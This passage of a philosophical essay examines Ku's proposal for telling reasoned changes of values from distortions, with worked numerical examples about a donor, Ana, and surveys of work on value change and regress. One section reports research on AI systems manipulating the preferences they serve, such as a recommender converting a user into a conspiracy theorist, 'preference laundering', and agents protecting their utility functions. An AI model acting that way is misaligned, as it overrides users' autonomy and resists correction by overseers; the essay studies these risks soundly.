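Ku distinguishes reasoned changes of values from distortions by their cause. In the thread under *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, she described distortions as "changes in value not governed by satisfying higher-order decision criteria", and gave noise, biases and mere associations as examples. She calls the lack of such changes agential identity and compares it to personal identity. She wants it to ensure that an AI system uncovers the person's own dispositions instead of a stranger's.

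The definition applies only to changes, so it doesn't count Ana's present values as distortions, however she came by them. If she likes brass bands because her grandfather played in one, an association caused the liking, but she had it before any simulation began. She therefore keeps it unless her criteria count against it. Distortion also differs from irrationality. If Ana is too busy to reflect, she falls short of her criteria, but her values aren't distorted.

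When a reader asked how anyone could assess how much distortion was happening, Ku gave the definition but no way to measure it. Measuring it would require further decisions, such as how to divide an effect that has two causes. Suppose an argument alone would raise Ana's weight on a distant patient from 2 to 4, and an advertisement alone would raise it from 2 to 3. Together they raise it to 8, because the advertisement gets her to read the argument properly. Of the total change of 6, the argument alone accounts for 2, the advertisement alone accounts for 1, and the remaining 3 requires both. The distortion is 4 if we attribute that 3 to the advertisement, 1 if we attribute it to the argument, and 2.5 if we split it evenly. Even if we could calculate all these numbers from a complete causal model of Ana's brain, we would still have to choose which split to use.

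### One person's bias, another's taste

A commenter in the same thread objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste. For example, a psychologist might see Ana's wariness about remaking herself as status quo bias, while Ana might see it as loyalty to who she is.

Ku replied that her examples of distortion are not part of the specification, only things she expects it to include. So the AI system could not look up Ana's wariness on a list of biases. It would have to find out whether the wariness works as one of the standards by which she judges values. If so, it is a criterion, and its effects on her values are reasoned. If it is only sluggishness that keeps her weights in place after she has concluded they should move, it is not a criterion. Traits with the same psychological label could therefore be a criterion in one person and a distortion in another, and I think this is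 a strength of the test.

The commenter also asked whether a criterion could itself be a distortion. Ku would not call it one even if the person rejects it, because it is then only an overruled reason. To reject it, the person has to appeal to another criterion or apply the same one to itself. So Ana's agential identity is intact if she gives up her wariness because another of her standards counts against it, but not if she loses that wariness after a blow to the head.

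The commenter also worried that much of what makes a person unique lies in her distortions. People usually think of a distortion as a departure from a perfect norm that is the same for everyone, so removing all distortions ought to make everyone alike. Ku, who mostly doubts that there are such norms, answered that even a shared norm can preserve differences if it takes a person's current state into account, as Ana's formula does. Suppose Ana's friend Carla uses the same formula but starts with weights of 20 and 12. Carla's best options are the equal pairs between 12 and 20, while Ana's are those between 2 and 8, so they would reach different values without any distortion.

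This reply protects the quirks a person already has, but not those she would pick up later. Ana might come to love sailing because she happened to sit next to a sailor at dinner. If applied before the dinner, Ku's procedure would give less weight to continuations in which that happens, which seems right, since a different neighbour might have made her love chess. But if an AI system recomputed her rational values after the dinner, her love of sailing would be part of the starting point, and agential identity would protect it, even though agential identity had counted against it the day before.

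### Five routes to the same values

In each of the following cases, Ana's weights change from 8 and 2 to 8 and 8, and the result scores −3 by her higher-order utility, so only the cause of the change can distinguish the cases. To help tell them apart, we can check whether she would still have reached V2 if her criteria had favoured putting neighbours first.

| Route | What changes her weights | Same result with criteria that favour neighbours? | Ku's test |
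|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | She sees that her own standard rules out counting distance | No | Reasoned |
| Drug | A stranger puts it in her coffee | Yes | Distortion |
| Advertising | Repeated pairing of the clinic with music and happy faces | Yes | Distortion |
| Admired friends | Trust in their judgment, or a wish to be like them | Depends which | Open |
| A year at the clinic | Learning, attachment, or a need to justify the year | Depends which | Open |

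The check can mislead. Suppose the argument persuades Ana, but someone was ready to give her the drug if it failed. She would then have reached V2 whatever her criteria were. The AI system has to look at what actually changed her and use such hypothetical cases only as evidence.

The drug also seems less like a distortion if Ana takes it on purpose. Suppose she has concluded that V2 is better, but her feelings don't change, so she takes the drug to change them. She chose the new values by her criteria and used the drug to adopt them, so the change seems to be governed by her criteria in Ku's sense. If the drug also dulls her love of brass bands, that part is a distortion, because it didn't follow from her criteria. An advertisement can likewise be harmless if it only prompts her to think.

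The influence of friends is harder to classify because people copy each other for several reasons at once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how interaction shapes preferences, going back to Gabriel Tarde's claim that beliefs and desires spread through imitation and social norms. Ana might think that the example of people with good judgment is evidence about what is worth caring about. She is applying a criterion if she follows her friends for that reason, but not if she follows them because she wants to belong, and she may be unable to tell which reason she acted on.

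Ana's year at the clinic combines even more causes. She learns that distant patients suffer as her neighbours do, which helps her apply her standard. She also grows fond of particular people, and she would like to think that the year she gave up was worth it. Kanwal and Tran report that people often come to value an option more after choosing it. Psychologists first attributed this to the discomfort of doubting one's own choice, or to people inferring their attitudes from their behaviour. Later research found that the effect occurs most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, and that it works through learning and inference. So Ana might be trying to justify her past decision, or she might be correctly inferring from her conduct that she cared about these patients more than she had realised. Ku's test does not settle the case because "a year at the clinic" describes where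 Ana was, not what happened in her mind. An ordinary observer would have to guess which explanation is right, though an AI system with the full causal model could find out.

### The right cause in the wrong way

Even when a criterion causes a change of values, the change may be an accident. Donald Davidson raised this problem for ordinary action in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and his belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip, and they caused him to loosen it, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

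Ana could change her values in the same way. She works out that V1 does badly by her criteria, and this upsets her so much that she stops sleeping and loses her warmth towards her neighbours. She ends up with weights of 2 and 2, which score −3, the same as V2. Her finding about V1 caused the change, and the new weights satisfy her criteria as well as any other pair would, but she didn't decide to adopt them.

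Ku therefore needs to require more than that the criteria cause the change. Her word "governed" suggests a stronger condition, which Christopher Peacocke's work on action in *Holistic Explanation* (1979) can help make precise. On his account, the details of what a person does must depend on the details of her reasons. Suppose Ana's criteria had recommended weights of 8 and 5. Reasoning from them would have led her to 8 and 5, but the upset would still have left her with 2 and 2, because the upset depended only on the news that something was wrong with V1. An AI system could run many such variations on the model of her brain.

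This kind of dependence may still not be enough to make a decision Ana's own. A friend who could read her criteria might give her a drug mixed to produce whatever values best met them, and she would then get the right values every time without deciding on them. This is a serious puzzle for a theory of free action, but it is less of a problem for Ku. Ku's procedure is meant to find the values that best meet Ana's criteria, and Ana doesn't need to deserve credit for reaching them.

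Ku could also use the decision algorithm to distinguish reasoned changes from distortions. A change would count as reasoned if it is one of the algorithm's higher-order outputs, and as a distortion if it happens in the brain because of something the algorithm leaves out. The algorithm would normally leave out insomnia. But a generous interpreter could include the upset as Ana's way of taking her standards seriously, so the distinction partly depends on how generous the interpretation is.

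### Values one can't know in advance

The year at the clinic would be a problem even without an accident. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. She imagines an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it is wonderful, but they now have a vampire's preferences, and you can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one. Her everyday example is becoming a parent. In such cases, people can't choose by imagining each life and picking the one they would prefer.

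Ana can know in advance that V2 has weights of 8 and 8 and scores −3, but she may not know what it is like to care about hundreds of strangers as she cares about her neighbours. It might exhaust her, or it might make old friendships feel shallow. If any of her criteria concern what having the values is like, she can't apply those criteria properly until her values have changed.

Ku's procedure reduces this difficulty by simulating Ana's life with and without the year away. But the Ana who returns from the clinic may also judge by different criteria. Suppose working beside the nurses has taught her that reliability matters more than impartiality, and none of her earlier standards recommended this new one. The causal test would then classify the change as a distortion, although people often learn what matters in this way.

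A more general criterion might justify the change. If Ana already believed that first-hand experience improves a person's standards, her new standard would satisfy an old one. Paul similarly suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. But discovery is too permissive as a criterion for values, because it would be met whether Ana came home callous or kinder. Agnes Callard describes a more selective attitude in *Aspiration* (2018). Someone who takes a music course because she has an inkling that there is something valuable in the music acts on a value she can't yet fully grasp. If Ana goes to the clinic with a similar inkling, she has at least a rough standard that the outcome could fail to meet.

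In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew asks how people should choose when their values will change, and proposes using a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. A simplified version for Ana leaves out her past selves and gives her present self a weight of *w* and her future self a weight of 1 − *w*. If she stays at home, she keeps V1 and gives to the near clinic, which is worth 8. If she goes away, she later gives to the distant clinic, which is worth 6 to her present self and 24 to her future self, for an average of 6*w* + 24(1 − *w*) = 24 − 18*w*. Going is better if *w* is less than 8/9.

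The average is the same if a drug gives Ana V2. It helps her decide what to do when she expects her values to change, but it doesn't show whether the change would be an improvement. She could give less weight to a future self whose values came from a drug, but she would then need a test like Ku's to decide which selves get less weight.

### Old distortions

Besides sometimes being too strict about new experiences, Ku's test can be too lenient about values that were distorted in the past. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed people who, like the fox in the fable, stop wanting what they can't have. He called this adaptive preference formation, a causal process that happens without the person's awareness, and contrasted it with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires to suit their situation. Ku's test makes much the same distinction for future changes. If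 Ana lost access to the distant clinic tomorrow and gradually stopped caring about its patients, that would be a distortion. It could be a reasoned change if she decided to stop caring because one of her standards for values is that they should leave her some peace of mind.

But suppose the adaptation happened years ago. Ana once had weights of 8 and 6, and the 6 sank to 2 after the banks stopped sending money to the distant country. Transfers are possible again, but Ku's procedure begins with Ana's present brain, so it starts from 8 and 2. This does little harm under her actual formula, which still favours equal weights. It matters more if her formula gives change a weight of 1½ instead of ½. Each step towards equality then loses more than it gains, so her best option is to stay at 8 and 2. If the banks had never stopped the transfers, the same formula would have kept her at 8 and 6.

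Simulating an Ana with plenty of open options doesn't solve this. According to Elster, adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing options become available again, so her weight on distant patients might return to 6. But her criteria wouldn't have caused that change either, so the causal test would count it as another distortion.

Adaptation of this kind is common in real life. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences at face value under structural inequality, because unequal power shapes what people want about work, care, risk and obedience. A woman who grew up believing that her own ambitions count for little starts Ku's procedure with that belief. She may well reject it by her other criteria, but if she doesn't, Ku's test gives no reason to remove it. By contrast, the evolutionary debunking arguments that Dale and Saad discuss count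 a value's origin against it, however remote that origin is. Ku could start the procedure from an earlier stage of the person's life, but would soon reach an age at which the person had hardly any criteria.

The commenter who raised the related problem of status games also said that people's fundamental norms at best leave their moral views very under-determined. Ku replied that her theory follows only the paths on which people reason correctly.

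That is a good answer if status only interferes with people's reasoning, but it doesn't deal with the under-determination. Ana's criteria rank all equal pairs from 2 to 8 alike, so correct reasoning leaves a tie that something else has to break. Suppose her friends admire generosity, and she settles on 8 and 8 in nine out of ten equally weighted continuations and on 2 and 2 in the other. The average is 7.4. Among friends who mock sentiment, the proportions might be reversed, for an average of 2.6. If the AI system marked down every continuation in which status broke the tie, it would be left with those in which a mood or a chance remark broke it, and the values she reaches in those have no better claim to be her rational values. Her criteria don't support any answer more exact than the range from 2 to 8.

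### AI systems that influence the values they serve

Whether a change counts as a distortion matters in practice because it may be easier for an AI system to change people's preferences than to satisfy them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by extending the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. In the extended model, a person's way of evaluating outcomes can change over time, including in response to the AI system's actions.

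Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but once converted, he rates each further step at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them reaches a total of +100 after three steps, so if it plans at least that far, its best policy is always to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks and other engagement implicitly pursue this kind of objective. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a similar risk in personalised language models, where a system gradually shifts a user's wishes towards its own objectives while appearing to serve the user.

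Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI system could have when a person's preferences change, and found that each either rewards questionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Judging everything by the person's final preferences gives the system even more reason to manipulate, while judging by the initial ones can lock the person into them. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if it does at least as well as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. If V1 and V2 are the only possibilities for Ana, doing nothing sends her money to the near clinic, which is worth 8 by both. An argument that persuaded her to switch clinics would lead to a result worth 24 by V2 but only 6 by V1, so the system could not offer it, even though the argument comes from her own standard.

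They also point out that one can retell a story like Bob's with the same numbers but make the influence seem desirable. The ratings alone therefore can't always show which influence is legitimate, which supports Ku's decision to look at the causes of a change inside the person. One limitation Carroll and colleagues name is that their reward functions can't directly evaluate a change from one reward function to another. They suggest that preferences about such changes, or meta-preferences, might capture legitimacy and autonomy better. Ana's higher-order utility would be a step toward modeling these preferences.

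Kanwal and Tran build on this work by constraining the path a person's preferences may take. One constraint limits the total conflict between her layers of preference, such as her momentary wants and her lasting commitments. Another limits how much she would regret the path, judged by the preferences she has at the end. The drug in Ana's coffee could pass both, because it would bring her weights into line with her standards and she would approve of the result afterwards. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences, but a limit on size alone would treat a sound argument and an advertisement alike if each moved Ana's weight by 6.

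*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) comes closer to Ku's view, arguing that developers need to understand the mechanism behind a change in people's moral preferences before deciding whether an AI system should follow it. In two cases of gradual drift, the people might have stopped weighing all the information or might have been working out what they thought. Their later answers deserve more weight only if they were working it out. Ignoring all drift to be safe would also do harm because, as *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones.

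Even a perfect test for distortion would not stop a system from distorting people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his present ambition will encourage him to become a poet and leave him with preferences that rate every later step at −10. Carroll and colleagues class coherent extrapolated volition with the objectives that serve one privileged set of preferences, and note that these can still lead a system to push the person away from that set. Ku's proposal would belong in the same class, because her test determines which values the system should serve, but the system could still distort the actual Ana while serving them, unless Ana's rational values included an objection to being distorted.

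Many people probably would object. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions. Some might object even to influence by good arguments. If Ana felt the same way, an AI that argued her into V2 would meet her standard about distance but violate her standard about who may change her mind. Her formula can't represent that conflict because it ranks pairs of weights without considering how she might reach them.

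## What justifies the higher-order criteria themselves?

Ana judges her values by two criteria, impartiality and a reluctance to remake herself, and she could question either. Her reluctance may be just timidity, or impartiality may deserve more than the double weight it has in her formula. To find out, she needs a standard for judging criteria, and she could then question that standard too.

In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson raised this difficulty for Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires. Frankfurt took the unwilling addict's second-order desire not to act on his craving to show where the addict himself stands. Watson replied that this is just another desire, and that being about the craving gives it no special authority over the craving. If it needs support from a third-order desire, that one will need support from a fourth. The addict might also not care which of his second-order desires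 wins, which would make him what Frankfurt called a wanton, one level up. Watson preferred to drop the hierarchy and distinguish what people judge to be good from what they merely want.

Frankfurt had already suggested in 1971 that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her desires, since that commitment settles all the higher questions at once. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he compared this to checking a sum. A person could keep checking forever, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that more checks would give the same result. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), he appealed to satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire if she understands her own state and has no interest in changing it. Satisfaction is not another desire, so it doesn't need support from a higher one.

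This stops the regress, but being satisfied with a standard is weak evidence that it is right. A person may have no interest in change because she is exhausted, or because she believes in natural ranks and has never heard an argument that troubled her. The comparison with arithmetic is more promising, but a sum has the same correct answer no matter who checks it, and it is unclear whether the same is true of criteria.

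Ku's view that criteria have authority because Ana reasons from them is fairly close to Watson's, but it doesn't explain why Ana should have these criteria and not others. In the thread under *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku wrote that we can judge whether a criterion is rational, but only by invoking "some (other unless reflective) higher-order criteria". A reflective criterion is one that applies to itself. Ana's reluctance could be reflective if it covers criteria as well as values, because it would then count against giving up the reluctance itself. Her impartiality applies only to patients, so she needs another criterion to judge it by.

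If every criterion must be evaluated by some criterion, and a brain contains only finitely many, then some must be evaluated by themselves or by each other in a circle. The alternative is a general standard that Ana can apply again at every level, without end.

### Deciding how to decide

Decision theorists met the same regress when they tried to account for the effort that thinking takes. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires her to act on everything that follows from what she knows, including the digit, but computing it might cost more than the prize. The natural remedy is to choose the best method of deciding, taking into account the effort each method requires. But choosing a method also takes thought, and may be harder than the original problem. Holly Smith's 1991 essay "Deciding How to Decide: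 Is There a Regress Problem?" is about this difficulty.

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) treats the regress mathematically. In its example, an agent can take either $100 or an amount fixed by a complicated formula. The formula might pay nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can read the formula without knowing what it comes to, so he has other options besides choosing between the two sums immediately. He could first try a calculator. If he doesn't know whether the calculator can handle the problem, he could buy a book of algorithms, but he may be unsure about the book too. Each way of resolving his uncertainty is another option that he may be uncertain about.

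Lipman starts with the set of actions, adds every procedure for choosing among them, then every procedure for choosing among those procedures, and so on. He proves that this process eventually reaches a fixed point, where adding another level changes nothing because the set already contains every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the set's own members. The finite levels may not be enough to reach this point, so Lipman extends the process transfinitely, collecting the results of all the finite levels and continuing from there.

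The theorist works through these levels to describe the agent's options completely, then assumes that the agent takes whichever option looks best to them. The agent doesn't have to work through the levels. Lipman thinks a theorist must make this assumption, since nobody can predict behaviour that rests on pure whim. He allows that the agent's perceptions may be totally inaccurate. So the result makes it consistent to model a person of limited rationality as choosing the best method they can see, but it doesn't guarantee that the method is good.

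This helps Ku show that the length of the hierarchy alone is not an objection, since her AI system has unlimited computing power and could work through the levels for Ana. But Lipman's example uses money to measure success at every level, while Ana's regress is about which measure to use. A complete list of her options would not settle that.

*On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) argues, roughly, that an agent may rationally stop deliberating once more deliberation is no longer clearly better than one of the acts she could take now. Ana could use this rule, since with $100 at stake, another evening spent on her criteria may not be worth it. The rule would justify her stopping, but not the criteria she stops with. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, takes the regress more seriously, as a challenge to the idea that someone who optimises is thereby rational.

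### Doubts about the rules for doubt

Another version of the regress begins with normative uncertainty, when a person knows the relevant facts but not what she ought to do. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) describes a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug, a human patient and two sick chimpanzees. The whole vial would cure either the patient or both chimpanzees. If she split it, the patient would recover almost completely and the chimpanzees would recover halfway. She thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to matter as much as a human's or not at all.

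With each complete cure valued at 100, splitting the drug is worth 99 if chimpanzees don't matter and 199 if they do, for an average of 149. Neither other option averages more than 100. MacAskill thinks Susan would be reckless not to split the drug, although splitting it is not the best option on either moral view she is considering. He concludes that there are second-order norms, which govern what to do when one is uncertain about first-order norms. He favours maximising expected choice-worthiness, the average of how good an option is by each theory, weighted by one's confidence in the theory. But Susan might doubt that norm too, and then she seems to need a third-order one.

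Brian Weatherson argued in 2014 that all norms are first-order and that there is no right or wrong way to deal with uncertainty about them. On this view, if chimpanzees do matter as much as humans, Susan should give them the whole vial, whatever she believes. This avoids the regress, but it gives her a norm she can't knowingly follow. Ku can't easily adopt this view, since her theory bases what a person ought to do on that person's own standards.

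Tarsney (2024), in *Metanormative regress*, takes an intermediate position. He accepts that at least one norm must bind everyone regardless of what they believe, but argues that it need not be a first-order norm. Ku seems to rely on such a norm, namely that people ought to value whatever their own criteria support. This norm would have to be an exception to Ku's general doubt about universal norms.

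Van Capelleveen (2022), in *Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless*, argues that second-order norms fail for an important class of decisions. Suppose Ana thinks an experimental treatment has between a 20% and 60% chance of working, and her evidence doesn't support any single figure. The treatment then has no definite expected value. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases, and Ana may be unsure which is right.

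Ana could adopt a single second-order principle, such as following whichever rule she finds most plausible. Van Capelleveen objects that the more adequate second-order principles also have to handle imprecise probabilities, so they are variations on the rules Ana is unsure about. If she stopped at the second order, she would be taking account of her uncertainty about the rules but ignoring the same uncertainty about their second-order versions, and it is hard to see what would justify this difference.

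Alternatively, she could go on to third- and fourth-order principles without end. In 2014, Andrew Sepielli hoped that each step up would rule out at least one option for good, which would leave an answer after finitely many steps, but he admitted that he hadn't shown this. Van Capelleveen describes a person for whom the hope fails because the principles she takes seriously disagree at every order. The hierarchy never determines that any of her options is permissible. Yet those principles all imply that some option is always permissible, so she can be certain of something the hierarchy makes false. He concludes that people should follow the true rule for imprecise probabilities even when they can't tell which rule it is.

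Philip Trammell has shown that an endless hierarchy can still produce an answer under some conditions. The number of acts and the differences between their values must be finite, and the values must be cardinal, meaning that the sizes of those differences are meaningful. Some further conditions apply, but they are too weak to single out any particular decision theory. If the hierarchy continues transfinitely, as in Lipman's model, weaker conditions are enough.

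An invented case shows why cardinal values help. Ana is again choosing between the certain treatment, worth 8, and the near clinic's experimental programme, worth 12 by the averaging rule and 0 by the cautious one. She doesn't know which rule to trust. At the second order she considers two compromises, which go a quarter and three quarters of the way from the lower value to the higher, giving 3 and 9. If she is equally unsure between the same two compromises at the next order, she gets 4.5 and 7.5, and after that 5.25 and 6.75. The values converge on 6. From the third order onwards they are all below 8, so she can choose the certain treatment without considering higher orders.

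A bare ranking leaves no gap to shrink in this way. If one rule ranks the programme first and another ranks it second, there is no position halfway between. This may be why the solution does not apply to van Capelleveen's case, since his principles only sort options into permissible and impermissible. This limitation of rankings is another reason for Ku to replace the ordinal utility functions of her first version. Rankings of lotteries, if coherent in the usual sense, would provide the information about differences that bare rankings lack.

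### When reflection settles a weight

To model the hierarchy's effect on a single criterion, let *x* be the weight Ana gives to impartiality, between 0 and 1, and 1 − *x* the weight she gives to her reluctance to change. V1 then scores −6*x* and V2 scores −6(1 − *x*), so V2 wins whenever *x* is above 0.5. Her original formula gives impartiality twice as much weight as her reluctance to change, so *x* = 2/3.

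Now she asks how much impartiality *should* count, and the weight she currently gives it affects her answer. That answer becomes the weight she uses when she asks again. The outcome depends on the rule that determines each new weight from the previous one.

| Rule for the next weight | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*x* + 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
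| 0.5*x* + 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.6125 |
| *x* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *x* | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 − *x* | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Under the rule 0.5*x* + 0.3, the weight approaches 0.6 from any starting value. If *x* is 0.6, the next weight is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 again, and from any other value each step halves the distance to 0.6. Reflection therefore favours V2 in the end, even if Ana begins with hardly any regard for impartiality, but only if she continues through enough orders. If she starts at 0.2 and stops at the second order, V1 still wins, and at the third the two are tied.

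This is the best case for reflection, because Ana's starting point doesn't affect the final weight. But the rule averages her present weight with 0.6, so the 0.6 was in it from the beginning. If the rule were 0.5*x* + 0.1, every starting point would lead to 0.2, and V1 would win just as reliably. To know whether 0.6 is the right weight, we have to ask why she should revise by the first rule and not the second.

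If reflection always leaves *x* unchanged, Ana will endorse whatever weight she starts with. She keeps V1 if she starts at 0.2 and adopts V2 if she starts at 0.8, and either way she can truthfully report that her standards survived reflection. Their survival would help justify them only if reflection could have rejected them, and here any weight would have survived.

Under 1 − *x*, Ana reacts against whatever she holds, perhaps because she suspects that any criterion she relies on heavily is a prejudice. If she starts at 0.2, she alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, and the winner alternates between V1 and V2. The rule has a fixed point at 0.5, but she will never reach it unless she starts there. So besides proving that a stable set of criteria exists, someone has to show that the person's reflection would lead to it. An AI system that averaged Ana's continuations might come out near 0.5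 if about half of them stopped on 0.2 and half on 0.8. This average would match the fixed point, but it would depend on when the simulated Anas happened to stop reflecting.

Some rules have no fixed point. Suppose Ana gives full weight to any criterion that currently has less than half, and none to any that has half or more. This rule changes every weight, which is possible only because it jumps at one half. A continuous rule that turns weights from 0 to 1 into weights in the same range always has at least one fixed point.

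The difference between converging on an answer and merely repeating it also appears when a rule applies to itself. In *The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021), Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or stake it on a coin toss for a mug worth 96. The gamble is worth 48 under expected utility theory and 24 under a more risk-averse theory. If she gives the two theories equal credence, she might average the values and get 36. But the averaging rule is also a theory, and she might give it some credence. If she gives it ½ and the other two ¼ each, the gamble's value *v* must satisfy *v* = ¼ × 48 + ¼ × 24 + ½*v*, so *v* is again 36.

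The circularity is harmless because only half of the answer depends on the answer itself, as in the rule that leads to 0.6. Russell points out that this works unless Rita is *certain* of the averaging rule, in which case the equation becomes *v* = *v*, which every number satisfies. A rule can therefore be used to evaluate itself, as long as other rules are used too.

### Stable but bad

A higher-order criterion can be stable under reflection without being justified. A man's father might teach him never to revise anything his father taught him. That rule is itself one of the things his father taught him, so it will meet its own standard however long he reflects on it. It would be just as stable if his father had poor judgment.

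On Ku's account, this man may use the rule to evaluate itself, because it is reflective, and he may also use his other criteria. Perhaps he thinks his neighbour is silly to follow a similar rule about his own father. If that standard has enough weight, it overrides the man's rule about fathers, and his rational values can change. If it doesn't, Ku has nothing else to appeal to. Her reply about status games doesn't help, because the man may start from this rule and still reason correctly.

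Even under a rule that isn't dogmatic, people can have reason not to find out whether the rule is right. In Russell's example, Rita can consult an oracle that will tell her which theory of risk is correct, after which she will follow that theory. Under both theories she should decline, even though consulting the oracle is free and seems an obvious thing to do. By expected utility theory, consulting it is worth 40 and gambling straight away is worth 48, because the oracle might persuade her not to gamble. By the risk-averse theory, consulting it is worth 22, less than either gambling (24) or keeping the sticker (32). Each calculation includes the case where the theory being used is false and Rita follows its rival, and treats her doing so as a loss. The realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues protect their utility functions for much the same reason.

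One remedy Russell considers is to use each theory only in the cases where it is correct. If expected utility theory is correct, Rita will gamble, which is worth 48. If the risk-averse theory is correct, she will keep her sticker, which is worth 32. Consulting the oracle is then worth 40 on average, more than the 36 for gambling. Ku could borrow this idea, so that a criterion wouldn't apply in situations where it ought to give way. But someone has to decide which situations those are, and the man with the father would say there aren't any. Russell also finds a drawback to the remedy. A person who always prefers to learn the truth about norms can't, in general, also always prefer to learn the truth about ordinary facts.

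Ku hopes for a theory that would correct itself, provided it started off "adequate". In the model, this would be something like the rule that leads to 0.6, except that it would lead to the correct weight from any starting point within an acceptable range. The man's rule about his father lies outside any such range. To show that her own theory lies inside the range, Ku would need some idea of what the correct theory is, or at least of what would count as getting closer to it.

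### Less for the near or more for the distant?

Even perfectly stable criteria can leave a decision open. Ana's formula gives weights of 2 and 2 the same score as weights of 8 and 8, −3, but the two pairs would make her a rather different person. Suppose she can either pay for one more patient's treatment or have a weekend away, which she values at 5. With weights of 8 she would pay for the treatment, and with weights of 2 she would take the weekend. Higher-order criteria may not settle the choice, because her formula could meet them and still produce the tie.

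It might not be a true tie. When two options are exactly equal, any small improvement to one makes it better than the other. Suppose weights of 2 and 2 have a slight advantage, such as being easier for Ana to explain to her children. If she still finds the question as open as before, the two options were never exactly equal. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, has long argued that options like these can be *on a par*, which she considers a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal.

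A formula that gives each option one number can't represent parity. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* offers a way to represent it with a set of functions, in its account of imprecise choiceworthiness. The resulting range of numbers doesn't mean we are unsure of the true one, just as giving Chile's latitude as 17 to 56 degrees south doesn't mean we are unsure where Chile is. For Ana, we could use two versions of her formula. The first subtracts 0.6 for each unit a weight is lowered and 0.4 for each unit it is raised, and the second swaps these amounts. Weights of 8 and 8 score −2.4 by the first version and −3.6 by the second, while weights of 2 and 2 score −3.6 and −2.4. Neither pair is better by both versions, and adding 0.1 to either pair's scores doesn't change that. Both pairs still beat V1, which scores −6 by both versions.

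Chang holds that when reasons don't settle which option to choose, a person may commit herself to one, and her commitment gives her a reason she didn't have before. If Ana commits herself to caring more about distant patients, she gains a reason to hold weights of 8 and 8 that a coin toss would not have given her. *Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang, 2025), a workshop draft, proposes designing AI around this view. Machines would work directly with information about values instead of measurable stand-ins, and they would leave genuinely hard choices to people. People's answers would reflect how human values were evolving.

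Ana's commitment may not be rational in Ku's sense. Her criteria recommend equal weights but not 8 over 2, so her choice of 8 has some other cause, and Ku would have to class it as a distortion. This seems harsh, since it groups a considered commitment with noise and mere association. Ku could avoid this result if Ana had a criterion that her own commitments should decide when her other standards don't settle a choice. Many people probably have a criterion like this. For someone who doesn't, the commitment would satisfy her criteria as well as anything could and still count against agential identity.

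The timing of the AI system's calculation also matters. Suppose it simulates Ana before she has committed to anything, and she settles on 8 and 8 in half of the continuations and on 2 and 2 in the other half. With equal weights, the average is 5 and 5. That pair also meets her criteria, but no simulated Ana committed to it. If Chang is right that a commitment gives a reason to the person who makes it, the simulated commitments give the real Ana no reason, and the system should report that anything from 2 to 8 is acceptable and let her choose. Ku's procedure always returns a compromise, so it would need a way to return a range.

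Once Ana has committed herself, the calculation changes because her present weights are now 8 and 8. Staying there scores 0, and moving to 2 and 2 would score −6. If she had committed herself to 2 and 2 instead, staying would score 0 and moving to 8 and 8 would score −6. Ku's theory would therefore support whichever commitment Ana had made, though her criteria had not favoured it beforehand.

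## Can higher-order criteria be found in people and in AI systems?

Every calculation about Ana has relied on H, a formula given in the example. We aren't given such a formula for real donors, so an AI system would have to work out a person's criteria from what she does, what she says about herself, or what happens in her brain.

### Dividing behaviour into values and errors

Behaviour is a poor guide to a person's values, even for an observer who has seen all of it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagined an observer who knows a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. The observer wants to divide this policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each act in each situation and represents her values. The planner turns a reward function into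 a policy, so it contains all her skill and biases.

The observer can't rule out any reward function this way. For any policy the person follows and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and still produces that policy. An AI system designed to serve her can't limit the damage by being cautious either, because whatever it does, there is some reward function by which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

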